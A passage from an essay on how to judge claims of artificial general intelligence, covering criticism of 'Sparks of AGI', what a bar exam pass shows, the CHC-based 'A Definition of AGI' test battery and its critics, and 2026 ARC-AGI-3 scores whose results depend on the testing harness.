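Critics objected to the Microsoft team's evidence as well as its choice of source. Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Wired in April 2023 that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". Ringer also warned that promoting a system as highly intelligent encourages people to trust it even when it is deeply flawed, according to the University of Illinois' *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). That July, Clark's *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom* (2023) reported similar doubts among cognitive scientists and suggested that excitement had swept aside 60 years of research.

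Outsiders also had no access to the version of GPT-4 that the team had tested or to its training text. A sceptic therefore could not ask that model for fifty TikZ animals and count the failures, or search the training text for stacking puzzles. Readers had to trust the team's judgement that its questions were new and its examples typical.

More openness would have dealt with most of these problems. But even if the team had published everything, readers would still have had to decide what a machine's success on a human test means.

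### What a bar exam pass means

In April 2023, the University of South Australia's *Has GPT-4 really passed the startling threshold of human-level artificial intelligence?* noted that GPT-4's results in bar exams and academic olympiads had given many people the impression that AGI was near. American law graduates generally have to pass a bar exam before they can practise. In much of the exam, candidates read short invented disputes and work out how the law applies to each.

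The bar exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's work. It is still useful because a person who can answer its questions can usually do a lot that it leaves out, such as noticing a gap in a client's story, asking about it, and remembering the answer the following week. Examiners don't need to test these abilities because candidates have already shown them in law school and ordinary life. They can also assume that nobody has memorised tens of thousands of past questions, so a candidate who gets most of the answers right has probably understood the rules.

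Bar examiners can usually assume that a person who passes hasn't seen a huge number of practice questions and can remember new information from one conversation to the next. GPT-4 may have seen that many during training, and it forgot each conversation when the next one began. Its pass is good evidence that it could answer bar exam questions, but doesn't show that it had the other abilities examiners take for granted in people.

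Evidence from law graduates about what the bar exam measures doesn't carry over to language models, which is a problem of construct validity. To find out what the exam measures in models, researchers could have many models sit it, give the same models real legal work, and ask lawyers to grade the work without knowing which model did it. If the models with higher exam scores also did better work, the exam would be a useful measure for models too.

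Defenders of the paper reasonably reply that AGI means the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, so a system that can do this has it, whatever is going on inside. On this view, validity is only a worry when a test stands in for something else. The tasks just need to be varied and unfamiliar, and newer models have provided much better examples than the paper's unicorn drawing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and won a randomised challenge in a video game that came out after the model's training data ended. The model can't have copied either result from its training text.

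I think this reply succeeds against the suspicion that models only memorise.

Testing is less successful at measuring breadth, because any set of tasks is only a sample, and researchers tend to pick tasks that are short and easy to grade. The questions in "Sparks of AGI" covered many subjects, but nearly all were typed problems that GPT-4 could finish in one conversation.

### A human test battery for machines

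*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the fullest attempt to make human tests work for AI. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The researchers chose this standard because humans are the only known example of general intelligence. The definition excludes physical skills and does not require a system to have the combined knowledge of all experts.

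"A Definition of AGI" bases its choice of what to test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists built the theory from factor analyses of a century of mental tests, and most major intelligence tests now follow it at least implicitly. Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 co-authors, is a psychometrician who has written much of the recent work on it. The paper adapts the theory into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

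| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities. Of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, four are for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback). Planning is one of the seven abilities in the 1994 definition, and here it is worth one point out of 100.

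GPT-4's zero for reasoning is surprising, since Bubeck's team had counted reasoning among its strengths. The assessments probably differ partly because the two teams gave credit for different things. Bubeck's team was impressed that GPT-4 could solve certain hard problems at all. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a model can do a whole kind of task, and usually treat a good score on one set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. They also recommend rewording questions to catch models that were trained on the answers.

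The total rose by 30 points between the two models. Ten of those points came from visual and auditory processing, and two more from working-memory tests that involve images or sound. So two-fifths of the improvement came from abilities that a text-only model could not have shown. A blind lawyer would lose all ten points for visual processing, but few people would conclude that the lawyer lacked general intelligence.

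The total also depends on the weights. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. If that domain counted for 30 points and the other nine shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 44. Leaving the domain out would raise the total to about 63. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total.

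"A Definition of AGI" compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is a stronger argument against adding up the paper's scores. But scoring a model by its weakest domain would be just as misleading as using the total, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, implying no progress between them.

### Criticism of the battery

In a podcast episode recorded on 8 December 2025, Hanna and Bender pointed out that Carroll, like Cattell, had signed the 1994 statement, and they treated the new paper as a repeat of "Sparks of AGI". Bender added that removing the eugenics would be harder this time because "it's kinda the whole paper". The signatures are relevant to the theory's history, but whether memory and reasoning are separable abilities depends on the test data.

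Bender argued that researchers cannot apply a test developed for people to something else without "redoing the construct validity work". One of the working-memory tasks is to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it. This shows how much a person can hold in mind, but a few lines of code can do it too. Bender joked that her Python script was "1% AGI".

The speed tests have the same problem. People who are quick at simple tasks also tend to do better on harder ones, so speed is informative when testing people. A pocket calculator multiplies 9 × 10 × 11 faster than any mathematician, but its speed is not evidence of other abilities. Bender imagined a machine built from rocks and tides that could do everything an AGI should, but extremely slowly, and asked why it would not count as AGI.

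Hanna and Bender also objected to the general knowledge questions, which treat European, American and world history as separate subjects. Bender traced this to the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take. A top mark in the US history exam earns a model one point if it also passes checks for memorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

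The Python joke is a stronger objection to individual tasks than to the whole battery. A script that reverses lists can't summarise a film or plan a journey, and a single system that could do everything in all ten domains would be general in the ordinary sense. The battery is therefore most convincing at 100% and hardest to interpret in the middle of the scale, where every current score lies. The project page by Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of 2026 have no official total.

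The ten domains also may not be the right way to divide a machine's abilities. They come from patterns in how people's scores vary, and models' scores may vary differently. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, whose 2024 study Hendrycks and colleagues cite, found that language models' abilities are also interrelated, but left open whether this indicated general intelligence or merely achievement.

Gignac and Eva Szodorai drew that distinction more fully in another 2024 paper. They proposed defining both human and artificial intelligence as the greatest capacity to complete new goals, through perception and thought in a person and through computation in a machine. Because the goals must be new, a model that does well on material resembling its training text has shown achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, as a student does in a school exam. On this view, GPT-4's bar exam pass is evidence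 of expertise, and the invented tasks in "Sparks of AGI" were a better way to look for intelligence, even though the team ran them informally.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their main goal and choose more specific goals. They said the term makes people think they agree when they mean different things, and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. Hendrycks and colleagues have made one definition much more specific, but they also mention a very different one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

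### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his fuller prediction that people would look back in a couple of years and date AGI to "about this time".

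Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious and declared that AGI had arrived. According to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was Huang's second such declaration that year.

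Much of the discussion was about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark introduced by Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026). It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. It therefore fits Gignac and Szodorai's idea of intelligence much better than a bar exam does. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline.

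ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees and can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes Astra saved. Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models, which preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Testing with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard harness.

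OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it grew too long, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from what remained of the record. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra's reasoning setting greatly affected its score with the standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. With the standard harness, raising the setting from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with the setting at "none". Extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly by letting Astra work out again what it had already worked out earlier in the game.

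Each score therefore describes a model combined with the software it needs to play a game at all. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, while the adapter is closer to how people use OpenAI's products. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see the adapter as a workaround, since they argue that developers use long conversation records to make up for models' lack of long-term memory. But people also keep their reasoning from one move to the next, so a test that discards a model's reasoning between moves is an odd way to compare it with a person.

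Constantin's headline gives the harness too much credit relative to the model. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation got Sol only to 38.3%, though on a different set of games, while it got Astra to nearly 100%. But Constantin was right to object to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

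ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, but the foundation did not claim that it was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, agreed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was impressed that Astra built explicit models of the games' rules, but wanted to know how robust that ability was and expected problems with open-ended work.

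Later models have scored higher still, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The OpenAI and Google models score almost the same with their adapters, but about 20 points apart with the standard harness. ARC Prize is already developing a successor that will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users complained about GPT-6.2 Astra's faults despite its perfect score.

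A bar exam score would need to be compared with performance on real work. Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmark results into an index, has made this kind of comparison. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index.
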